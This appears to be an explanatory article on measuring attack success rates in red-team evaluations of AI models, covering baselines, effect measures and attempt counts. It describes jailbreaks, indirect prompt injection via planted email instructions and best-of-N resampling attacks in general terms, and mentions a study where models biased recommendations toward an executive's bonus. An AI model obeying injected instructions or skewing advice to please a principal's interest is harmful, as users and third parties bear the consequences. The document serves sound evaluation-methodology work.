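# Attack success rate baselines and the design of red-team evaluations

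## What an attack success rate measures and what it is compared with

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. In AI, red-teamers try to get a model to do things that its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping with a crime or leaking a user's files. Many red-teamers only collect examples of failure, but increasingly they also measure how often attacks succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals in a test set for which a judge rules that the attack succeeded. If a test has 200 goals and the attackers achieve 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. Developers quote ASRs when they claim that a new model is safer than the last one or that a new filter stops most attacks, and researchers quote them to show that one attack method works better than another. These claims are comparisons, so they depend on how the rate was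 measured and which other rate it is compared with.

### The parts of a test

The target is the AI system under attack, together with its settings. These include the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation), the maximum length of an answer, the temperature (a number that controls how random the choice of each word is), and the safeguards around the model. In August 2026 OpenAI tested updated versions of its GPT-5.6 models for resistance to attack without the full set of protections it uses in production, so a real attacker would face filters that the test left out. OpenAI reported the results as a "defender success rate", where higher is better, which is roughly 100% minus the ASR.

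The goals are the harmful things the attacker wants done, and testers usually write each one as a plain request. The attack is whatever the attacker does to get that request past the defences.

When the attacker is the user, the attack is a jailbreak. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. A mild example, from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is to type the request in uneven capitals, lIkE tHiS. Both a person and the model can still read it easily, but safety training that covered only ordinary spelling may not carry over to it.

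In a prompt injection the attacker is somebody else and the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools, to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the agent to send a greeting to a stranger. If the agent sends the greeting, the attack has worked. It can work because the model receives its instructions and the outside material in a single stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. NIST calls this form "indirect" prompt injection, since a user can also type overriding instructions directly. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests built from exactly such pairs, a legitimate user task and a malicious injection task hidden in the data that the agent reads. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST.)

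The last component is the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. For an agent, the judge can simply check whether the agent carried out the injected task. Success is harder to define for a chatbot. Anthropic's automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards, and counted it as a success if the two shared enough detail. Judges also make mistakes, which can bias a comparison of success rates.

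The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. It suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but the usual figure is the share of goals that attackers achieve. If five different attacks are tried on each of ten goals, and exactly one of the five works for each goal, then 20% of the attacks succeed but attackers achieve 100% of the goals. The meaning of the rate therefore depends on how many tries each goal gets.

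The rate therefore depends on more than the model, and a model's rate has no clear meaning unless the attack is specified. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists the model, the procedure for drawing out the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method as things an observed harm rate depends on. Changing any of the other four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three fairly small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and with the same judge, the ASR ranged from 6% for requests translated into less widely spoken languages to 100% for requests wrapped in persuasive argument.

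### What "baseline" can refer to

A baseline is the rate a tester compares a result with. Papers and safety reports use the word for at least five different comparisons, often without specifying which.

The plain-request baseline is the success rate of the harmful requests when no attack is applied. Comparing an attack's success rate with this baseline shows how much the attack adds to simply asking. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, plain requests succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna-7B, and the persuasion attack added 76 percentage points. On Llama 2-7B, plain requests never succeeded and the persuasion attack reached 22%. The attack tried up to five versions of each request, so some of the gain may come from the extra chances. A high baseline may also mean that the requests were not very harmful.

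Testing a defence requires an undefended baseline, which is the success rate of the same attacks on the same system with the defence switched off. Anthropic sent 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated to two versions of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one with and one without classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Because only the defence changed, the comparison isolates its effect. Both rates are percentages of prompts, whereas most studies report percentages of goals. The undefended model still had its safety training and blocked 14% of the prompts by itself. The baseline was as high as 86% partly because Anthropic had included many of the most effective attacks then known, along with some designed to get past classifiers.

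A baseline can also be an attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built new prompt injections against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack, which CAISI calls the baseline attack, had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. Because the agent was the same, the increase measures the improvement in the attack. It also shows that the earlier 11% was a poor estimate of how often a determined attacker could succeed.

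Developers releasing a new model tend to compare it with the previous one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and Sol 59% in one set of tests, on jailbreaks that seek forbidden help with cyberattacks. If every answer short of a refusal counted as a success for the attacker, the ASR would have fallen from 41% to 8.5%. This comparison may be enough for a customer choosing between the two models, but a researcher who wants to know which safety technique caused the improvement learns much less from it, because many other things change between models. Developers also retest new models with jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones, as OpenAI did here, and a test set made up of attacks that beat the old model is biased against it. OpenAI also ran new rounds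 of automated attacks on Astra, which is the natural remedy for this bias.

The baseline can also be an existing defence. When Anthropic described its next generation of classifiers in 2026, it repeated that the first generation had reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, compared with an unguarded model. For the new "exchange" classifier, which reads a user's message and the model's answer together, it reported that successful jailbreaks by human red-teamers fell by more than half compared with the earlier classifiers. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), calls the exchange classifier "our baseline" and reports that the final system takes a fortieth as much compute to run. Within one company's line of work, "baseline" has therefore meant both a model with no classifiers and a classifier that was itself a recent improvement. Both uses are legitimate, but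 a reader who assumes the first meaning when reading the second text will badly misread it.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the headline result. Suppose a fixed set of attacks achieves 86 of 100 harmful goals with no defence, 10 with an existing defence and 5 with a new one. The new defence stops 81 of the 86 attacks that succeed against the undefended system, a 94% cut, and 5 of the 10 that succeed against the existing defence, a 50% cut. The 94% is useful to a company that has no defence. But the existing defence already stops 76 of those 81 attacks, so a company that uses it and is considering a switch should look at the 50%, or better still at the drop from 10 goals to 5. If a developer publishes only the 94%, readers can't tell whether the new defence is better than the existing one. A worse defence that let through 12 goals could still claim an 86% cut.

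This arithmetic assumes that the three rates came from the same attacks on the same goals, scored by the same judge. Published rates often differ in at least one of these respects, and subtracting one from another may then be meaningless.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues approach the problem through measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify things that can't be observed directly, such as democracy or intelligence. They give the example of a hypothetical clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new one. These figures describe what happened to the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, the researchers have to infer something about patients outside the trial and assume that three-year survival is a fair sign of "better", given side effects and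 cost.

Suppose a trial compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Because some patients die in the third year, the new treatment could look better even if it had no effect. Enrolling thousands more patients would only make the mistaken conclusion look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues found similar comparisons in well-known jailbreak papers. In one case, an attack had hundreds of tries at each goal, while the attack it was compared with had one.

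The argument depends on distinguishing the percentage observed in the drug trial from the probability it estimates, which is the chance that a patient from the wider population survives. An ASR likewise estimates an attack success probability, the chance that an attack of a given kind achieves a goal of a given kind on this system. That probability has a definite value only once somebody specifies which attacks and which goals it covers.

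A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Much of the vocabulary comes from NIST. An attacker may want to misuse the system, make it act against its purpose, put it out of service or steal private information. The attacker may only be able to send queries, as in most jailbreaks, or may control a document that the system will read, as in prompt injection, or may control the model's parameters. The attacker's knowledge can range from almost nothing (a black-box attack) to everything, including the model's weights (a white-box attack).

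Chouldechova and colleagues turn this into something that fixes a probability. Their threat model has three components:

- a success criterion, stating exactly which responses count as harmful for a given request;
- a distribution of goals, stating which harmful requests the test is about and how much weight each kind has;
- the conditions of the attack, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

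The tester also sets a rule for combining the results of single attacks into a verdict on each goal. A real test only approximates the ideal, because it uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals.

Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate fail this condition however accurately they are measured. So do many comparisons between kinds of harm. A report may state that a model is more vulnerable on adult content than on crime because the ASR is higher there, but if the adult-content requests were mild and the crime requests extreme, the gap may reflect the severity of the requests rather than the kind of harm. The comparison would be reasonable if both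 sets of requests were representative samples of what real users ask, and the claim would then be about the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Coherence can also fail when attackers prepare differently. An attack tuned on the same goals used to score it has an advantage over one tested on new goals, which is why CAISI developed its injections on one random subset of user tasks and measured them on another.

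The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each observed rate must be a sound measurement of its own probability. A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers more often for one model than for another will create a gap between two equally safe models. Using the same test for both models does not guarantee validity either. If a developer has trained the newer version of a model on the test questions, a lower ASR on that test no longer measures what it did for the older version. Different tests can also give comparable results. A Canadian service, for example, needs different test material in English and in French, but the two results can be comparable if both tests use the same definition of harm.

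A measurement can be free of error and still have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

This standard is demanding, and part of it cannot currently be met. Nobody has a census of what attackers want, so in practice whoever runs a test chooses the distribution of goals. Documenting that choice lets readers check whether two tests used the same distribution, though it doesn't make the choice correct. Often readers can't check even that, because a literature review by Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were frequently ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation.

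### Finding failures without a rate

Much red teaming needs neither an attack success rate nor a baseline, because its purpose is to show that a failure exists. One confirmed successful attack proves that the system can fail in that way and gives the developer something to fix. It may also reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a version of Claude guarded by its classifiers. Over a week, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chat exchanges. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of the four used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions. It is hard to say what one divided by 339, or by 300,000, would estimate, because participants learned from their failures, could see from an automatic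 grader how close they were, and were competing for a prize. The important finding is that a universal jailbreak existed. Earlier, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one, which was encouraging but could not show that none existed.

Kaur quantifies this asymmetry. Suppose we want to know whether a model can produce a certain harmful output under any method of asking, and the testing procedure has a 5% chance of falsely reporting such an output. One reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by twenty (1/0.05). A clean result barely changes those odds when the output is rare, because a model that can produce it would usually have tested clean too. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single finding doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

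Large competitions can yield both sorts of evidence. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, a result that doesn't depend on the rates. The number of successful attacks also differed sharply between models. Using those differences to rank the models by safety would again mean comparing rates, so a reader would first want to know whether participants tried equally hard to attack all 13.

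## Choosing how to express a safety gain

There are several ways to combine two comparable rates, with and without a defence, into a single figure for the improvement. Medical researchers have argued about this choice since at least the 1950s, because drug trials also produce two rates to compare. Most of their conclusions apply to attack success rates with little change.

### Three measures of the same change

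Call the undefended baseline p₀ and the rate with the defence p₁, both written as fractions, so that 80% is 0.8. The common measures are:

- difference in percentage points: 100 × (p₀ − p₁);
- relative reduction: (p₀ − p₁) / p₀;
- odds ratio: [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

The difference is how many fewer harmful goals attackers achieve out of every 100. The relative reduction is that drop as a share of the attackers' original success rate. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 80% means odds of 4 (80/20). The odds ratio is the factor by which the defence multiplies the attackers' odds of success, so a smaller number means a better defence.

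Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 40%. The absolute reduction is 40 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 50%. The odds of success fall from 4 (80/20) to 0.67 (40/60), an odds ratio of 0.17.

The odds ratio of 0.17 is easy to misread. Published reports quite often treat an odds ratio as if it were the ratio of the two rates, according to *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for writing medical evidence reviews. This mistake always makes the effect look bigger. Here the ratio of the rates is 0.5, so the defence halves the number of successful attacks, and reading 0.17 as "83% fewer successful attacks" badly overstates its effect. When both rates are low, the two ratios are nearly equal and the mistake does little harm.

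A result can be expressed in all three ways if the paper gives both rates, as *AlcaTRAz* (2026) does for the jailbreak defence of that name. A judge scored responses to malicious prompts from 0 to 10 on 33 models, and the share scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. That is a fall of 22.9 points, a relative reduction of 46% and an odds ratio of 0.37. The paper also reports that the mean score fell by 32.6%, from 6.65 to 4.48. This is also a percentage reduction, but not in a success rate, because a mean can fall when bad answers become milder as well as when there are fewer of them. Anyone comparing the defence with a rival's "percentage reduction" would need to know which kind the rival reported.

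### How the baseline changes the picture

Now suppose a second team tests the same defence with weaker attacks, which succeed only 4% of the time when the defence is off, and the odds ratio is still one sixth. The defence then cuts the odds of success from 0.042 (4/96) to about 0.007, which is a success rate of about 0.7%. The absolute reduction falls from 40 points to 3.3, while the relative reduction rises from 50% to 83%. Depending on the attacks and the measure, a developer could honestly say that the defence lowers the success rate by 40 points or by 3.3 points, or that it prevents half or five-sixths of successful attacks.

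The same thing happens in medicine when patients differ in how likely they are to fall ill. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that cuts the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk. Without treatment, about 20 in 100 moderate-risk patients would have a stroke, so the treatment lowers their risk by 8 percentage points. Among mild-risk patients, 15 in 1,000 would have a stroke, so it lowers their risk by 0.6 points. Doctors would have to treat 13 moderate-risk patients to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 mild-risk patients.

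Relative and absolute reductions contrast most strikingly when the baseline is low. In *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, Shannin and Brumback (2022) discuss a large COVID-19 vaccine trial in which 185 of 14,073 people given the placebo fell ill, compared with 11 of 14,134 given the vaccine. The relative reduction is 94.1%, and the absolute reduction is 1.24 percentage points. Both figures are correct. The absolute reduction is small mainly because few people caught the disease during the trial, and it would have been larger in a worse wave.

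People react differently to relative and absolute figures even when the facts are identical. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* of risk reductions in medical reviews reports that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug that halves the risk of death than one that lowers it from 2% to 1%, though both descriptions can apply to the same drug. There is no obvious reason to expect buyers of AI safeguards to be immune to this.

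Evaluators also choose whether to count successful or failed attacks, which can greatly affect the size of a relative change. If the attack success rate falls from 4% to 1%, successful attacks fall by 75%, while failed attacks rise from 96% to 99%, an increase of about 3%. The difference is three percentage points either way, and the odds ratio simply becomes its reciprocal. The choice matters for relative changes because some developers now report the defender's success rate instead of the attacker's.

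### Comparing methods tested at different baselines

Suppose one team reports that method A cut the attack success rate from 80% to 40%, and another team, using its own attacks, reports that method B cut it from 4% to 1%.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without and with the method | 80% → 40% | 4% → 1% |
| Difference | 40 points | 3 points |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 75% |
| Odds ratio | 0.17 | 0.24 |

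Method A looks better on the difference and the odds ratio, while method B looks better on the relative reduction. Norton, Miller and colleagues call this "rank reversal" and prove that it can arise whenever researchers rank treatments they have not compared directly. The difference particularly disadvantages B, because a method tested at a 4% baseline can lower the attack success rate by at most 4 points, even if it stops every attack.

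To choose between the methods, a reader has to guess how each would have done at the other's baseline, and each measure implies a different guess. If relative reductions carry over, A would reduce 4% to 2%, compared with B's 1%, and B would reduce 80% to 20%, compared with A's 40%, so B is better at both baselines. If odds ratios carry over, A would reduce 4% to 0.7% and B would reduce 80% to only 49%, so A is better at both. If differences carry over, B would reduce 80% to 77%, and A would reduce 4% to minus 36%, which is impossible. Higgins and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem, in which a 10-point reduction applied to patients with a 7% risk leaves them with a risk of minus 3%.

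Shannin and Brumback offer a quick way to check whether the choice of measure matters, which is to calculate the ratio of success rates and the ratio of failure rates for each method. They prove that if both ratios favour the same method, the odds ratio and the difference must favour it too. The two ratios disagree for A and B. B has the larger relative cut in successes, but A triples the share of failed attacks, from 20% to 60%, while B barely changes it. Even if the ratios agreed, that would settle less than it might seem to, because the two methods would still have faced different attacks.

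### What would make a gain carry over

Whether a measure stays constant depends on how the defence works. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) takes its title and starting point from a 1958 paper by Mindel Sheps. For a treatment that lowers a risk, Sheps recommended counting the bad outcomes and comparing them as a ratio. According to Huitfeldt and colleagues, that ratio will be the same for different groups of patients when the treatment prevents the outcome in some fraction of people, that fraction is the same in each group and unrelated to people's initial risk, and the treatment never causes the outcome.

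A filter might meet these conditions. If it catches half of all attacks that would otherwise succeed, and whether it catches an attack is unrelated to how readily the model complies, it will reduce an attack success rate of 80% to 40% and one of 4% to 2%.

Other defences would behave differently. If safety training makes every goal harder by the same amount on the logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use to turn a score into a probability, then Colnet and colleagues' analysis implies that the odds ratio stays constant among goals of equal difficulty. Or suppose a patch closes one trick that attackers needed for 3 of the 100 goals in the test. If they later add attacks that achieve other goals, the baseline rises but the patch still removes 3 percentage points.

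Small side effects can disrupt any of these patterns. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* points out that even a little treatment-related harm can make the relative reduction vary with baseline risk. Suppose the filter above halves the successes but also confuses the model, so that 1% of the goals that used to fail now succeed. An 80% baseline then falls to 40.2%, almost the same as without the side effect. A 4% baseline falls only to about 3%, which is a relative reduction of 26% instead of 50%.

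For attacks, which raise the rate, Sheps's rule is instead to compare refusals, because those are the outcomes the attack could still have changed. Colnet and colleagues illustrate this with Russian roulette. The game kills one player in six, but it can only kill players who would otherwise have lived. In a group already close to death, the game adds almost nothing to the death rate, though the gun is just as dangerous. Similarly, a jailbreak that makes a model comply with a sixth of the requests it would otherwise refuse adds about 17 percentage points if the model refuses everything, and about 3 if it already complies 80% of the time. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, persuasion added 76 points on Vicuna-7B, which was the maximum possible because the model already complied with 24% of the plain requests.

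No single measure of effect has proved reliably constant in medical data. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, reports that relative effects generally vary less with baseline risk than absolute ones, but shows that the rule can fail. Andersen divided the patients in two trials into low, intermediate and high risk. In a trial of intensive blood-pressure control, the risk ratios were fairly steady across the three groups. In a trial of adrenaline for cardiac arrest, they differed substantially, and the differences in percentage points were steadier. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that critics have challenged the arguments for the general rule, partly because standard statistical tests detect variation in differences more readily than in odds ratios.

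*The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk (2022)* argues that the odds ratio should replace the ratio of risks in clinical research. Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, had already called this case circular, because its proponents assume a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then use that model to show that it is constant. They also looked at 20,198 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of several studies) and found that how well either ratio carried over varied from one setting to another. Their evidence seems stronger, and there is even less reason to expect a ratio to stay constant across settings in AI, because attackers can change their methods in response to a defence, which diseases mostly can't do.

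The remedy is to test both methods on the same attacks against the same system. With a shared baseline, all three measures improve whenever the defended rate falls, so they give the same ranking. If A lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 40% and B lowers it from 80% to 30%, B is better on every measure. The ranking may still change under stronger attacks, so the test attacks should resemble those the defence will face.

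Testers should also publish both raw rates. Readers can compute any measure from these, but they can't recover either rate from "a 75% reduction" alone. Medical papers have the same problem. In a review cited by Shannin and Brumback, 35% of 222 papers did not report the underlying risks anywhere.

It also helps to give the raw rates separately for easy and hard goals, much as Xiao and colleagues advise reporting how effects vary with baseline risk. A red team could sort its goals using results from earlier, separate runs. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity* favors a similar approach for patients, grouping them with a prediction tool built on outside data, because a tool fitted to the trial itself can exaggerate how much the patients differ.

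### Why ratios become unstable near zero

A relative reduction divides by the baseline, so when the baseline is small, a small error in it changes the result a lot. Suppose a test has 100 goals, and attackers achieve 4 without a defence and 1 with it. The relative reduction is 75%. If one goal had gone the other way in each run, giving 3 and 2, the reduction would have been 33%. With 80 and 40 successes, the same two changes move the reduction only from 50% to 48%. The difference in percentage points shifts by 2 in both cases.

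*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) provides a real example. It tested whether AI models that report to a chief executive recommend deeper investment cuts when the executive's bonus depends on short-term profit. The study measured a bias rather than an attack success rate, but the arithmetic is the same. One remedy was a sentence telling the model to identify conflicts of interest before giving its recommendation. In the three available models that had shown the bias, the remedy reduced it by an estimated 33%, with a 90% interval from roughly a 20% increase to a 66% reduction.

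So and Imas also calculated the reduction against a smaller baseline, the extra bias that models showed when they reported to the chief executive instead of an outside auditor. This gave an estimate of 75% for the same remedy, with an interval of about −90% to 256%. The reduction was 4.3 points against either baseline, with an interval of −1.8 to 10.4. This interval also includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the remedy works, but it is much easier to interpret. They explain that a ratio's uncertainty can become extreme when resampling the data brings the baseline close to zero, and they treat the reduction in points as the more stable summary.

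A measure of bias can fall by more than 100% because a bias can reverse direction. An attack success rate can't fall below zero, so its relative reduction can't exceed 100%. The reduction has no such limit on the negative side. If 1 attack succeeds at baseline and 5 happen to succeed against the defence, the "reduction" is minus 400%.

When the baseline is exactly zero, neither ratio is defined. Higgins and colleagues describe the usual fix, which is to add a half to each of the four counts (successes and failures, with and without the treatment). The result then depends heavily on the number added. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, persuasion took Llama 2-7B from 0 to 11 successes on 50 requests. Adding a half to each count gives a 23-fold increase in the success rate, while adding a tenth gives a 111-fold increase. The difference in rates, 22 percentage points, can be calculated without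 adding anything to the counts.

### Which measure suits which decision

Percentage points are the natural measure for deciding whether to deploy a defence, because that decision usually depends on how much harm the defence will prevent. If attackers pursue 10,000 goals a month, and the test represents them well, a 40-point fall in attack success rate means 4,000 fewer successes and a 3-point fall means 300 fewer. Multiplying the number of successes prevented by the average damage from each gives the expected harm avoided, which the developer can weigh against the defence's price and the legitimate requests it wrongly refuses. Higgins and colleagues recommend absolute measures for trade-offs of this kind. However, the estimate depends on a realistic baseline. If real attackers succeed far less often than the red team did, a gain measured from an 80% baseline will greatly overstate the benefit.

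Ratios are better suited to comparing how defences work. Suppose two filters each stop half of the attacks that reach them, independently of each other. Used in sequence, they reduce an 80% success rate to 40% and then to 20%. The first filter removes 40 percentage points and the second removes 20, but only because of their order. The relative reduction is 50% for both. A researcher deciding which mechanism to develop further should prefer the relative reduction, provided the baseline is high enough to measure it well. Independence is a strong assumption, since an attack that gets past one filter may be more likely to get past the other.

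The odds ratio also has technical advantages. Applying it to a baseline never gives an impossible rate, and it treats successes and failures symmetrically. Its main drawback, apart from being hard to read, is that it does not average sensibly over a mixed test set. Suppose half the goals start at 80% and half at 4%, and a defence has an odds ratio of 0.17 on each half. The overall rate falls from 42% to about 20%, which is an odds ratio of 0.35, about twice the ratio for either half. Colnet and colleagues show the same effect with an invented drug whose odds ratio is 0.17 for men and for women but 0.26 for everyone together. Differences in percentage points do average sensibly. The falls of 40 and 3.3 points in the two halves average to the overall fall of 21.7 points. The overall relative reduction, 52%, lies between the 50% and 83% of the two halves, but is close to the first because nearly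 all the successes come from the easy goals.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses both scales. The researchers sent eight models the same harmful requests with and without jailbreaks, and the rate of unsafe responses was 18.65% with jailbreaks and 11.08% without. They call the 7.57-point difference the "resilience gap". Their summary gives it as "7.57%", which a reader could mistake for the relative increase, which is 68%. An earlier version found a gap of 19.8 points, but the researchers warn against treating the drop as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

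To grade models, Maple and colleagues divide each model's rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference model. A model with at most half the reference's rate gets "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more gets "Poor". This gives buyers a simple ranking, but the grade depends on the reference as well as the model. A model that gives unsafe responses 6% of the time would be "Poor" against a reference at 2% and "Good" against one at 5%. Only the top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference, because it requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less.

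## Fixing how many attempts the attacker gets

A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a harmful request on one try and answer it on the next. An attacker who can keep trying is therefore more likely to succeed than a single test suggests. Testers have to decide how many attempts to allow per goal, and they usually call this number N. ASR@N is the share of goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

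### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, so the chance of achieving the goal is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Now take a defence that halves p, from 1% to 0.5%, on every goal in a test.

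| Attempts per goal | Without the defence | With the defence | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 points | 49% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 24 points | 38% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7 points | 0.7% |

A developer and a critic can both correctly report very different results for the same defence, which saves 24 goals in every 100 if the developer allows 100 attempts but almost none if the critic allows 1,000. The difference in attack success rate with and without the defence peaks at about 25 percentage points, near 140 attempts, and shrinks with fewer or more attempts.

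With the defence, the attacker needs about twice as many attempts to reach any given chance of success (200 instead of 100 for a 63% chance). Whether that matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and this can fail in either direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, while a hundred attempts may really be one attempt repeated. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report finding the second problem in their own experiment, where they had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model whose randomness they had switched off. Reading the responses didn't reveal the problem, because each was a genuine answer from the model. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 in their main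 corrected runs. A low figure isn't always a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt will return the same stock refusal each time.

### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

The most lopsided comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues analyzed was between two jailbreaks of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreak and 0.31 for an established attack. Their jailbreak left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control the model's randomness. It drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model selected the most promising of the 392 responses to each goal for the judge. The established attack refined its prompt over 500 steps and then drew a single response.

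An attack with a 1% chance of working on a goal in each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 which attack is more effective at equal effort. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count the rival attack as successful if any of 392 prompts from its 500 steps worked.

They also checked whether the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 under almost all of them, but the rate over 49 tries rose with the temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed while raising others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance on each try becomes a substantial one over 49 tries. Most of the apparent advantage came from combining varied output with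 many tries.

The simplest way to use many tries is to repeat the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and after 50 tries each the success rate was 0.83. The requests came from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who counted a jailbreak as successful on a goal if any of roughly 50 tries worked. Their best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, and many of the others fell below 0.6. But their plain-request baseline allowed only one try and scored 0.31. A jailbreak scoring 0.6 seems to double the attacker's success over that baseline, but it does worse than sending the plain request 50 times.

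The 0.83 calls for caution because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses, and because they set the temperature to 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise at a default temperature of 0.8, asking Llama 2 7B each of their 50 plain requests 100 times. The judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, but none when the model answered each request once. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since false positives accumulate over many samples, but an informal check by hand still gave about 42%. The best of the eight jailbreaks in the same paper reached 30% on this model, but with only one response per goal, so concluding that plain requests work better would again mean comparing unequal numbers of attempts.

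Resampling is the baseline a new attack must beat, because resampling takes no skill and captures the whole benefit of having N tries. If a jailbreak with 50 tries achieves more goals than the plain request sent 50 times, under the same settings and the same judge, the jailbreak itself accounts for the difference. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting the result of a single plain request, so that readers can see how much comes from repetition and how much from the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline, the "best-of-N" jailbreak, which makes small random changes to the request's text before each try.

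### Why goals of unequal difficulty break the formula

Using the formula to work out the success rate for N attempts from the rate for one usually gives the wrong answer. CAISI repeated its attacks on five injection tasks, such as getting an agent to run a malicious script or send out phishing emails. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. Putting 57% into the formula gives almost 100% for 25 attempts.

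The formula holds for a single goal, but the five tasks differed greatly in difficulty. More attempts add little on tasks where the attack nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Suppose 10 goals out of 100 have a 10% chance per attempt and the other 90 are impossible. The average is 1%, the same as in the table above, but ASR@100 is just under 10% instead of 63%. For two or more attempts, applying the formula to the average always overstates ASR@N unless every goal is equally hard, because raising a goal's per-attempt success rate adds less to its ASR@N when that rate is already high.

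Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each goal. 99.8% of attempts failed against the first defence and 95.6% against the second, so an attempt was about 19 times as likely to succeed against the second. Yet attackers achieved 12 goals against the first defence and 10 against the second. Given the two average rates, the formula predicts about 21 and 99 goals.

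The per-attempt and per-goal results differ because the first defence's successful attacks were spread more widely across goals. It let through only about 23 attempts, but these covered 12 goals, while the second let through about 440 on just 10 goals. A difference of two goals is too small to show which defence is better, but the single-attempt success rate alone would have made the first look much better.

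*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed best-of-N attacks on several leading models, using 159 requests from the public HarmBench collection. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with N, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across requests rose much more slowly. Once attacks had succeeded on most requests, the share that had not yet succeeded shrank roughly as a power of N, so each tenfold increase in attempts removed about the same fraction of what was left.

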